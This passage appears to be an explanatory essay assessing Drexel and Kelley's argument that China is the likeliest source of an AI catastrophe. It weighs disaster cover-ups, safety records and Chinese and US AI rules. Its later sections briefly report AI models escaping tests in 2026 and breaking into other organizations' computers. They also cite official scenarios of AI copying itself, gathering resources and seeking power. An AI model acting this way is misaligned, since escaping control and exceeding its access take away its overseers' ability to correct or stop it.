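# "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe": the argument that China is the likeliest source of an AI disaster

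## What do Drexel and Kelley argue, and how do the parts of the argument fit together?

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs on 30 May 2023, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue that the danger of accidents with artificial intelligence (AI) is greatest in China. They give three reasons: Chinese companies and officials take technological hazards lightly, the government is in a hurry to overtake the United States, and the state tends to hide accidents and then handle them badly.

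"China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" appeared six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, during a heated public debate about AI. Much of that debate was about autonomous weapons and whether machines smarter than people might one day end humanity. Drexel and Kelley granted that the military worries deserved attention, but they set aside the most extreme scenarios and focused on engineers who cause a disaster by accident.

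Drexel and Kelley both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on national security and defense policy that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded in 2007. CNAS calls itself bipartisan and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, takes no institutional positions, so the essay represents only Drexel and Kelley's views. Drexel is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another think tank. Kelley left to advise the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, according to her CNAS biography.

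The essay opens with the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, a civilian power station in Ukraine. It was the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War, though people who feared a nuclear disaster had mostly feared the arms race. A flawed reactor design and a series of operator mistakes caused it, and the Soviet authorities made it worse by bungling the emergency response. Drexel and Kelley put the radiation released at 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and cite estimates of premature deaths that range from hundreds to tens of thousands. The comparison shifts attention from weapons to ordinary engineering. It also illustrates their account of how disasters happen, in which somebody makes a mistake and a government then makes the consequences much worse. Chernobyl is thin evidence for that account, because a single case can prove that such a disaster is possible but not how often to expect one.

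### What counts as an accident, and what as a catastrophe

Drexel and Kelley's thesis is about AI accidents, in which an AI system causes serious harm that its developers or users did not intend. It does not cover misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. They call China's use of AI against the Uyghur people in Xinjiang a catastrophe already, but it falls outside the thesis because it is deliberate.

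Their own examples do not all fit neatly into this distinction. The 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices, was an accident, and they fear that AI systems reacting to one another at machine speed could crash markets again. They also worry about new pathogens and toxins, citing drug researchers who used AI to come up with 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in less than six hours. That was a deliberate demonstration, and anyone who made one of the compounds to hurt people would be misusing the technology. An accident would require something like a laboratory making a dangerous substance without understanding what it had made. Cyberattacks can involve both misuse and accident. Russia deliberately launched the NotPetya malware against Ukraine in 2017, but most of its spread to computers across the globe was unintended. Drexel and Kelley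 expect that an AI-powered attack could spread out of control in the same way.

The difference between accidents and deliberate misuse matters when comparing countries. Haste, censorship and frightened officials are reasons to expect blunders, but they are much weaker evidence of where a terrorist with an AI model would choose to work.

In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published soon after the essay, Drexel sorted the dangers differently. The first kind is dangerous new capabilities, such as more sophisticated bioweapons. The second is technical failures, such as a weapon system that mistakes a school for a bunker. The third is the problems that come from building AI into complicated financial or military systems that people then rely on too heavily.

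"Catastrophe" has a fairly exact meaning in this work, which Drexel spelled out a year later in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report he wrote with his CNAS colleague Caleb Withers. They grade crises by the state response each requires. An emergency requires local crisis management, and a disaster requires regional crisis management. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response and causes large-scale losses of life or economic vitality, with effects that are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". An existential risk threatens to overwhelm every state and to end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. Drexel and Withers think catastrophic risks are less speculative and nearer in time than existential ones, and CNAS (2024) called them more likely in its announcement of the report.

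Because that definition includes the word "mismanaged", an accident that would be a disaster in a competently run country can be a catastrophe in a badly run one. How a government behaves in an emergency therefore helps determine, by definition, what counts as a catastrophe.

### Why accidents might be more common in China

Drexel and Kelley start their argument with public attitudes, citing a 2022 poll in which the Chinese public was the most optimistic in the world about AI and the American public was among the least optimistic. Kelley cautioned in Webster's interview that this optimism alone does not make China more dangerous, and that people should worry about where it comes from.

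Drexel and Kelley attribute much of this to "disaster amnesia", their name for a society's failure to learn from disasters because the state suppresses knowledge of them. In the United States, an industrial disaster fills the news, the public gets angry, and legislators write new rules. Drexel and Kelley cite Ohio, where lawmakers were working on safety regulations after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and burned at East Palestine in February 2023. In China, the state censors the story and often falsifies the death toll, so the public can't demand a remedy and the government avoids the pressure that would force it to learn. Business owners seldom answer for their mistakes, so they take chances with safety. People also forget the worst results of new technology, so it comes to look almost free of risk, and the next risky project meets less resistance than it should. Their example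 of what this climate can produce is He Jiankui, the scientist who secretly edited the genes of human embryos and shocked the world with the result in 2018.

This argument depends on public pressure being the main way safety improves, which is open to doubt. A government can investigate an accident in secret and tighten its rules without telling anyone, and engineers can learn from failures abroad. Drexel and Kelley come closest to answering this when they say that even the Chinese scandals that became public led to loudly announced reforms with little effect on safety. That answer works only if the historical record supports it.

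Drexel and Kelley's other reason to expect more accidents is China's ambition in AI. The Chinese government has committed to making the country "the world's premier artificial intelligence innovation center" by 2030, and they estimate that it invests tens of billions of dollars a year in the sector. They also quote Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, who wrote approvingly of Beijing's willingness to accept AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

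They also claim that in rivalries between great powers, the challenger usually accepts far more risk than the incumbent. This is plausible, since a country that is behind may have to gamble to catch up, while the leader has a position to protect. The claim separates their essay from earlier writing in the same circles, which treated the danger as shared rather than greater on one side. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019), which CNAS also carried on its site, warned that the perception of an AI race would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, and a commentary from CNAS (2022) treated AI accidents as a threat that Washington and Beijing ought to reduce together.

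Drexel and Kelley state the claim better than they support it. Their cases, which range from the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's forced industrialization drive, to the commercial satellite launches of the 1990s, are all examples of Chinese haste. None compares a challenger with an incumbent in the same race, as the claim requires. The reasoning also depends on who is ahead, so if China took the lead in AI, the United States would become the likelier source of a disaster by the same argument.

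### Why an accident might grow

The last part of Drexel and Kelley's argument is that if an AI crisis came, the Chinese government's response would make it far worse. They concede that China's AI drive "has not yet produced any crises".

Containing an accident depends on someone noticing the problem early and reporting it to superiors. Drexel and Kelley argue that local officials in China risk their positions if they do this and may well keep them if they stay quiet, so they suppress the report. Their superiors then learn of the problem late, when it is larger and more embarrassing, which gives them more reason to conceal it. Drexel and Kelley find this pattern in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, the spread of HIV through contaminated blood in the 1990s, and the SARS and COVID-19 outbreaks. Kelley added in Webster's interview that whistleblowers in China have essentially no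 protection and rarely raise public awareness, so many must doubt whether coming forward is worth it.

None of these cases involved AI, and they are better evidence about some AI accidents than others. If a pathogen escaped from an AI-assisted laboratory, the same hospitals and local officials that dealt with SARS would have to deal with it, so the precedents seem to apply almost directly. A financial market crash would be visible abroad within minutes, so officials could hardly hide it, though they could still deny their part in it and slow the repair.

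Drexel and Kelley write that disaster could strike anywhere, and that the United States "confronts a high risk of costly failures" because American companies lead in pioneering new capabilities. This concession is larger than it looks, because it makes risk depend partly on how much dangerous AI a country has, which none of their three reasons covers.

### From two claims to a ranking of countries

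The essay claims that a given amount of AI activity causes more accidents in China than elsewhere, and that an accident there is more likely to grow into a catastrophe. Even if both claims are true, it doesn't follow that the next AI catastrophe will probably come from China, because that also depends on how much AI activity takes place there. If far more takes place elsewhere, a catastrophe may still be more likely to start outside China.

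A ranking of countries needs a third quantity, exposure: how much dangerous AI capability a country builds and uses, and so how many chances there are for an accident. Drexel and Kelley offer no formula, but what their conclusion requires can be written in one line:

**expected catastrophes = exposure × accident rate × chance of escalation**

The accident rate is the number of serious accidents per unit of exposure, and the chance of escalation is the share of those accidents that become catastrophes. The table uses invented numbers to show how exposure, the accident rate and the chance of escalation work together. In it, one unit of exposure is one powerful system running for a year in a place where it could do great harm.

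| Case (invented figures) | Exposure | Accident rate | Chance of escalation | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.10 |
| China, much worse on both claims | 40 | 2% | 30% | 0.24 |
| China, somewhat worse on escalation only | 40 | 1% | 15% | 0.06 |

With the harsher figures China produces 2.4 times as many catastrophes as the United States, from well under half the exposure. With the milder ones it produces fewer, although an accident in China is still half as likely again to get out of hand. The tipping point is easy to find. China comes out ahead only if

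(China's accident rate ÷ US accident rate) × (China's escalation ÷ US escalation) > US exposure ÷ China's exposure

and the right-hand side here is 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5. With exposure 2.5 times smaller, China must be more than 2.5 times worse on the other two factors combined. The harsher case clears that bar (2 × 3 = 6) and the milder one does not (1 × 1.5 = 1.5). If the two countries had the same accident rate, China's chance of escalation would have to exceed 25%, against 10% in the United States.

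So a reader can accept everything Drexel and Kelley write about Chinese censorship and still think the United States is the more likely source of a catastrophe. The disagreement would be about the size of the gaps, which Drexel and Kelley don't estimate.

The three factors also aren't independent. Secrecy keeps people from learning from the last accident and delays the response to the next one, so evidence that secrecy matters less for AI would weaken both of the essay's claims. Haste raises the accident rate and also exposure, because a country in a hurry puts more systems to use. China's position behind the United States lowers its exposure, because the most capable systems are elsewhere, but if Drexel and Kelley are right about challengers, it also raises the accident rate. The essay doesn't establish which effect is larger.

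Some of the figures that Drexel and Kelley cite to show China's strength in AI are also evidence of its exposure to an AI disaster. They report that China produces about 45 percent more top-tier AI engineers than the United States, and that in 2021 it accounted for nearly 30 percent of citations in AI journals, against 15 percent for the United States. These figures measure exposure only indirectly, because they don't show how far China uses AI in dangerous settings, such as controlling a power grid. Drexel and Kelley also argue that Chinese firms can steal or copy foreign models, which would narrow the gap with foreign developers. But Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating.

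The formula counts catastrophes regardless of their size, so a market crash and a pandemic each count as one. If Chinese concealment also made catastrophes bigger, the count would understate the danger from China. Drexel and Kelley's phrase "most severe" could be read as including this effect.

### The "outsized likelihood" of 2024

A year after the essay, Drexel and Withers put the thesis into a longer study of AI and national security. *Catalyzing Crisis* sorts the things that shape catastrophic AI risk into four "dimensions" of safety:

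- **New capabilities:** what AI newly allows people to do, including abilities that its makers did not plan or have not yet discovered.
- **Technical safety challenges:** the ways in which a system itself can fail. It may satisfy the letter of its instructions and miss their purpose, for example, or slip out of human control.
- **Integration into complex systems:** what happens when people trust an automated system too much and lose the skills to do without it, or when connections are so tight that one fault sets off the next.
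- **Conditions of AI development:** competitive pressure between companies and between states, deficient safety cultures, too little investment in safety research, a society's resilience, and how long engineers remember past failures.

The first three correspond to the dangers Drexel listed in Webster's interview, and they apply wherever people build AI. The case against China rests almost entirely on the conditions of development. In their summary, Drexel and Withers call "the outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. They give the same three reasons as the essay: the Communist Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents.

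The body of the report is a little more guarded. In the section on deficient safety cultures, Drexel and Withers argue that Chinese research funding rewards risky approaches to new technology and that the country's AI leaders take pride in their government's appetite for risk. But they also acknowledge more recent signs of a "budding AI safety consciousness". They narrow the claim about challengers as well, saying that the countries that take the greatest risks are those that see themselves as *slightly* behind. And they accept that America's lead, whatever its strategic value, could add to the overall risk by making Beijing feel that it has to catch up. The finding was also a forecast. In mid-2024 they judged that existing deep-learning systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, did not yet significantly change the risk of catastrophe in any one field, at least not obviously.

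"Outsized" could mean large in proportion to China's share of the world's AI activity, which is a claim only about accident rates and escalation. It could also mean larger than any other country's, which requires a view on exposure. The Homeland Security Digital Library's summary, *AI and Catastrophic Risks for National Security*, uses something like the second sense when it says that AI catastrophes "are more likely to originate from China". The grounds that Drexel and Withers give support the first sense much better. Only one of the three, the push to accelerate AI, bears on exposure, and they do not estimate how far it has narrowed the gap in exposure between China and other countries.

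In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a CNAS study of the wider US-China AI contest, Drexel considered diplomatic agreements, industry forums and national safety cultures as channels through which Washington and Beijing shape catastrophic risk. He judged China's deficient safety culture "likely the greatest risk vector", despite the government's regulations, which the earlier article's thesis had not mentioned.

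## Does the history of disasters show that authoritarian states turn accidents into catastrophes?

Drexel and Kelley's strongest examples hold up fairly well. Chinese officials hid the early spread of HIV, SARS and COVID-19, and more people fell ill as a result. But a few selected cases can't show how often an accident in China becomes a catastrophe, and China's record on industrial safety since about 2003 contradicts their claim that the country hardly learns from its disasters.

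### What officials hid, and what it cost

In the early and mid-1990s, collection stations in rural central China paid farmers for blood plasma. Staff pooled the blood of many donors, extracted the plasma and returned the remaining red cells to them, so one person with HIV could infect everyone in the pool. There had been warnings in Hebei province, where investigators had already blamed cross-infection during collection for hepatitis C and malaria among plasma donors in 1985 and 1993, according to *Eighteen-year follow-up report of the surveillance and prevention of an HIV/AIDS outbreak*. In neighboring Henan, the worst-hit province, doctors who raised the alarm about HIV lost their posts or faced harassment, and the central government did not publicly admit to a serious epidemic until 2001.

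Drexel and Kelley write that at least one million people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving transfusions. Scholarly figures are much lower, though they cover only sellers. *HCV 6a Prevalence in Guangdong Province Had the Origin from Vietnam*, a paper on hepatitis C, cites 300,000 donors infected with HIV in Henan's plasma drive. *HIV-Infected Former Plasma Donors in Rural Central China* counts 37,084 people in two national databases who caught the virus by donating plasma, almost 80 percent of them from Henan. The true number is unknown, partly because of the cover-up. It is surely higher than the database count, which misses anyone who died without a test, but these papers don't support a figure of one million.

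Hebei discovered HIV among plasma donors in 1995 and closed all its plasma centers that year. According to the study of the province, infection by this route stopped immediately. Henan had the same ruling party and censors, so the political system alone doesn't explain what happened there.

The figures for SARS are sounder. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak in February 2003 but kept understating its size until April, when a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted. The government then sacked the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official case count jumped from 37 to 339. Drexel and Kelley's estimate of "about four months" of concealment is therefore fair, even slightly low. Their figure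 of 774 deaths matches the WHO's count, but it covers the whole outbreak, including 299 deaths in Hong Kong, and a new disease would have killed some of these people under any government. Once the cover-up ended, China helped stop the virus within about three months.

Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, on 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues. The Associated Press later reported, from internal documents, that the head of China's health commission privately described the situation as grave on 14 January. The public learned six days later that the virus was spreading between people. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had brought in its controls one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier. Concealment did not cause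 all of the delay, since doctors needed some of that time to understand a new disease. Drexel and Kelley add that seven million people had left Wuhan by 20 January, but the city's mayor put the number at five million by the lockdown three days later, and many of them were going home for the New Year.

Two of the article's other claims are weaker. It suggests that COVID-19 "may well have been" a Chinese high-tech accident. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about this for years, and the CIA had low confidence in its January 2025 assessment favoring a laboratory origin. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the data it requested. The missing data is good evidence of secrecy, but it doesn't establish that there was an accident. The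 article also states as fact that Chinese nuclear tests killed nearly 200,000 people. That number appears to come from Jun Takada, a Japanese radiation physicist, who estimated it by modeling the fallout because he had no death records. Nobody can confirm it without Chinese health data, so it is better read as one contested estimate.

### Why bad news travels slowly

Officials everywhere are tempted to hide bad news for the career reasons Drexel and Kelley describe. In a country with a free press, though, hiding it is risky, because a reporter or an opposition politician may publish the story anyway. Censorship reduces that risk, and it also deprives the government of a second source of information.

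The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known version of this argument, which concerns famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he wrote that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because voters punish governments that let people starve and newspapers alert governments to hunger early. During the Great Leap Forward, he noted, Chinese leaders believed they had 100 million tons more grain than they did, because local officials had exaggerated their harvests. Drexel and Kelley put the famine's death toll at 30 million.

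Sen's work also shows the danger of counting only catastrophes. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India and China and calculated that India's higher rate meant as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. India's press was good at reporting sudden disasters but much worse at making governments deal with everyday hunger.

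After SARS, China tried to fix its reporting by building an online system that let hospitals alert Beijing directly. When the new bird flu H7N9 appeared in 2013, the government told the WHO promptly and shared the virus's genetic sequence, and foreign health officials praised it. Drexel and Kelley leave this case out. They do point out that China had spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another SARS, and that the same thing still happened in Wuhan.

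### What comparisons between countries show

Cross-country statistics avoid the problem of hand-picked cases. In *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025) studied 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018 to see whether politics affects how many people die once a flood has struck. They controlled for the flood's severity and length, the number of people in its path, the terrain, recent experience of floods, and local and national levels of development. Fewer people died under governments that answer to their citizens and run effective institutions. However, armed conflict was the strongest political predictor of deaths, and democracy and good institutions had only modest effects in the typical flood. Their effects were larger in the deadliest floods, the finding that best supports Drexel and Kelley's argument.

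PRIO's research summary, *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, estimates that average flood deaths worldwide would fall by nearly half if every country had New Zealand's level of democracy, institutional quality and peace. By that estimate, politics, including war, changes flood deaths by a factor of about two on average, though the gap would be wider for the worst-governed countries. China is hard to place on this scale because it is peaceful and has a capable bureaucracy, but its government barely answers to the public. The study relies on reported deaths, so if authoritarian governments hide some of theirs, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

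Floods are also a long way from engineering failures, and there the democracies have a poor record of their own:

- **Bhopal, 1984.** A pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide leaked poisonous gas over an Indian city and killed thousands. A company audit had found serious hazards two years earlier. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had published repeated warnings, and nobody acted on them.
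- **Deepwater Horizon, 2010.** An explosion on an oil rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. BP put the leak at about 5,000 barrels a day when it was more than ten times that, and later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress.
- **Fukushima, 2011.** A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the nuclear accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator, Tepco. The company took two months to admit that reactors had melted down.
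- **Britain's contaminated blood, 1970s to early 1990s.** The health service gave more than 30,000 people blood or blood products that carried HIV or hepatitis C. In 2024 a public inquiry found that officials and ministers had hidden the truth for decades.

The British case is the closest match for Henan, and it undermines any simple contrast between open and closed societies. Democracies eventually exposed and investigated all four disasters, which should make the next one less likely. But somebody has to expose an accident within days or weeks to stop it from growing, and Britain's free press did not do that.

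These lists don't show how often accidents become catastrophes, because Drexel and Kelley picked accidents that did, and the list above does the same for democracies. Comparing the rates would require a list of all serious accidents in both kinds of country, including those that were contained and forgotten. Any such list would still omit successful cover-ups, and China probably has more of those.

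### Has China learned from its accidents?

Drexel and Kelley claim that even the Chinese disasters that became public led to little real reform. Coal mining is the best test of this claim because it used to kill so many people. Official figures show nearly 7,000 deaths in 2002. By 2020, deaths had fallen to 228, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety*, although the country was mining more than twice as much coal.

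"China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" accuses the Chinese state of routinely falsifying death tolls, so it is reasonable to worry about the reliability of these numbers. During the COVID-19 wave of 2022–23, the government reported about 83,000 hospital deaths, while Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Network Open* (2023) 1.87 million excess deaths among adults over 30 in two months. For coal, however, some outside evidence supports the official figures. China Labour Bulletin, a labor-rights group based in Hong Kong, kept its own map of work accidents and found in *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* that the official figures roughly tracked its data. Wright (2021) examined the official data in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* and concluded that safety had almost certainly improved remarkably.

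The cause of the improvement is less clear. Wright partly credits economic development and changes in the labor market, but thinks government policy was central to the speed and size of the improvement. China Labour Bulletin mostly credits mine closures and mergers and a fall in demand for coal, and saw little sign that mine operators had become more careful. The party also gave local officials quotas for work deaths. According to a review in *The China Quarterly* of Jie Gao's book *Work Safety Regulation in China*, the quotas brought impressive reductions in deaths, though progress was harder in coal mining than in some other industries. So the career incentives that Drexel and Kelley blame for cover-ups can also save lives if the party punishes officials for deaths, although the threat of punishment also gives officials a new reason to hide deaths.

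An explosion in May 2026 at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province shows the limits of the improvement. It killed at least 82 people and was China's worst mining accident since 2009. Chen and Woo reported that concealed tunnels, falsified drawings and unregistered miners contributed to the disaster. The mine's owner allegedly kept two sets of maps and monitoring systems, one for regulators and one for real production, and hid working areas behind false doors and sprayed concrete during inspections. These details come from Xinhua, the state news agency, via the state-run China Daily, so the censors did not suppress the story. But Fortune (2026) reported that regulators had flagged the danger two years earlier, and the mine had stayed open. Such concealment was not unusual. Inspectors shut 510 illegal hidden workfaces across the country in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Deadly Mine Blast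 Exposes Hidden Operations in China's Coal Sector* (2026).

The authorities then investigated the county's party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion (Zhang, *In China's coal country, party chief called to account*, 2026), and opened a case against a provincial safety official (Liang, *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast*, 2026). Drexel and Kelley might call this scapegoating, but the safety checks that followed were expensive. China's coal output in June was 9.7 percent lower than a year earlier (Reuters, *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident*, 2026), and a government that only wanted to appear active is unlikely to have accepted that loss.

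The article's other examples of failed reform are weaker still. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011 and killed 40 people, workers buried part of the wreckage, then dug it up after a public outcry. A government investigation blamed badly designed signals and poor management, and the railways cut their top speeds. The high-speed network has since grown to several times its size without another collision of that kind. Such a collision would be hard to hide, because passengers could report it from their phones.

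The gene-editing scientist He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence in 2019. In 2021 China made implanting gene-edited human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Drexel and Kelley complain of loopholes, and they have a point, since critics such as the sociologist Joy Zhang say that China's 2023 ethics rules do not clearly cover private companies. But the criminal law is stricter than it was before He's experiment.

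Even the rocket example in "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" weakens its argument, because the rockets became safer although the public learned very little about the crash. That crash, in February 1996, killed a still-disputed number of villagers. Another Long March rocket failed that August, but from October 1996 the rockets flew without a launch failure until 2009. Engineers had found the fault behind the February crash with help from American satellite companies, which Washington later penalized for helping.

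### Does disaster amnesia explain Chinese optimism about AI?

Drexel and Kelley think Chinese people are optimistic about AI partly because censorship has hidden technological failures from them. In Joe Webster's interview, Drexel repeated a saying that America is in its *Black Mirror* phase with technology while China is still in its *Star Trek* phase. Kelley doubted that China would leave that phase soon, because its media offer no lessons from failure.

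Their evidence is Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of 19,504 adults in 28 countries in late 2021. In China, 78 percent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. But agreement was nearly as high as China's in several countries with elected governments and a much freer press, and it was near the average in Russia, which censors heavily.

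| Country | Agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 78% |
| Saudi Arabia | 76% |
| India | 71% |
| Peru | 70% |
| Mexico | 65% |
| Russia | 53% |
| Average of 28 countries | 52% |
| United States | 35% |
| France | 31% |

The pattern fits economic development better than censorship. World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) drew that conclusion from the same poll, and Drexel and Kelley partly concede it, writing that new technology accompanied China's escape from poverty. The sampling also exaggerates the gap with America. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China and other emerging countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and in the poll as a whole 59 percent of highly educated people saw more benefits than drawbacks, against 45 percent of the least educated. The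 ranking has been fairly stable since, with China at 83 percent, Indonesia at 80 and the United States at 39 in the 2024 edition.

In a national survey of Chinese consumers that Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker published in 2018, about 47 percent had a negative view of genetically modified food and only 12 percent a positive one. If censorship made people trust technology in general, their views should have been more favorable. Disaster amnesia may still affect how companies and officials behave, but it is a poor explanation of the polls.

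### How far the cases carry over to AI

China has done best with dangers that recur. People died in coal mines every week, so the government could count the deaths, set targets and punish the officials who missed them. It has done worst in the first weeks of a new kind of danger, when nobody knew how to classify the problem and a local official had to decide whether to report it. The first serious AI accident would probably be more like the outbreak in Wuhan than like a mine explosion. The history supports Drexel and Kelley on this point, and better safety statistics from mines and railways do little to weaken their argument.

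The comparison is weaker on the question of who holds the information. Henan's officials could hide an epidemic because its victims were poor villagers whom few outsiders visited. An AI system used around the world can fail in front of foreign customers and researchers, whom Chinese censors can't silence. Inside a company, though, only a few dozen employees may know about a dangerous test result, and the mine owner with two sets of maps is then a better precedent than the frightened official. Such an owner deceives the government along with everyone else, and BP and Tepco showed that companies in democracies will also try to do this.

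## Is AI development in China more dangerous today than in the United States?

Overall, AI development in China is probably not yet more dangerous than in the United States. The most capable models are American, and the models known to have escaped from tests in 2026 and broken into other organizations' computers were also American. But Chinese developers publish less about testing for catastrophic risks, and the rules that bind them mostly deal with other things. A Chinese model may therefore be more likely to cause an accident than an equally capable American one.

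In 2023, Drexel and Kelley anticipated two objections on these points. The first was that China already regulates AI. They replied that its rules mainly protect the regime and keep Chinese firms competitive. The second was that Chinese AI lags behind. They replied that Chinese developers can steal or copy foreign models and strip out the safeguards.

### What China's rules cover

China's main binding rules for chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023, less than three months after the article appeared. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a company must register any public service that could sway opinion and pass a security assessment before release. It must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable.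 A model could meet all these requirements and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

The measures also exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company's internal experiments. Some of the worst American accidents of 2026 began in such experiments.

| Document | Date | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Registration and assessment of public services |
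| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | All AI risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI | April 2025 | Recommended standard | 31 kinds of risk, mainly to do with content and individual rights |
| Emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | Guidance | How companies should prepare for and handle incidents |
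| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | October 2025 | Binding | General provisions on AI risk monitoring and assessment |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidelines | Stopping and reversing improper actions by agents |

China's regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, enforces the binding rules. It had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and in June 2025 it announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against abuses such as fake nude images and cloned voices. But it is not publicly known to have held back a model because of a catastrophic risk. On the binding rules, then, Drexel and Kelley's answer has held up well.

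The argument describes Chinese officials' current worries less well. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, raised the possibility of loss of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The committee thought a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 revision added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets the revision as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Thorbecke reported that the third version, from September 2026,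 refers to a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control.

The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The May 2026 guidelines are more specific. They cover agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines are too recent to have much of an enforcement record.

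In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects evidence of China's willingness to cooperate, also quotes him calling for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems. The speech is not binding, but Chinese officials pay close attention to what Xi wants, and the party's quotas for workplace deaths showed that pressure from the top can improve safety. In August, a Foreign Ministry official said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

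Drexel and Kelley's point about motives also matters less here than it may seem, because a government determined to keep control of its population has selfish reasons to fear software that nobody can control. Such a government may also be overconfident. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. That might work for a system in a Chinese data center, but not for copies already running abroad.

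### How American rules compare

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report incidents within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues point out that both laws cover loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help with weapons, which China deals with only in guidance. However, each company writes its own plan.

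Federal officials have also intervened case by case. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a White House task force began work on incident reporting in October. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December the task force had given developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. They also described three bills, none of which had become law, that would let the government block dangerous models.

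American law is therefore better aimed at preventing catastrophe, but it leaves much of that work to the companies. The Chinese government regularly checks AI systems before release, but mostly for other purposes.

### What the developers do

The best Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. The framework sets "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions when crossed, and "red lines", which can halt a model's development or release. The laboratory also tested current models for abilities such as cyberattack, self-replication and deception. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

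China's leading AI companies had not adopted such tests systematically. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale technological risks, assessed seven companies in its summer 2025 index. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities. The two Chinese companies did not, but neither did Meta or xAI.

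Seventeen Chinese companies pledged in December 2024 to test their models for safety before release. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack ability without publishing the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad comparison of company practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June, with a highest possible score of 4.3.

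| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C |
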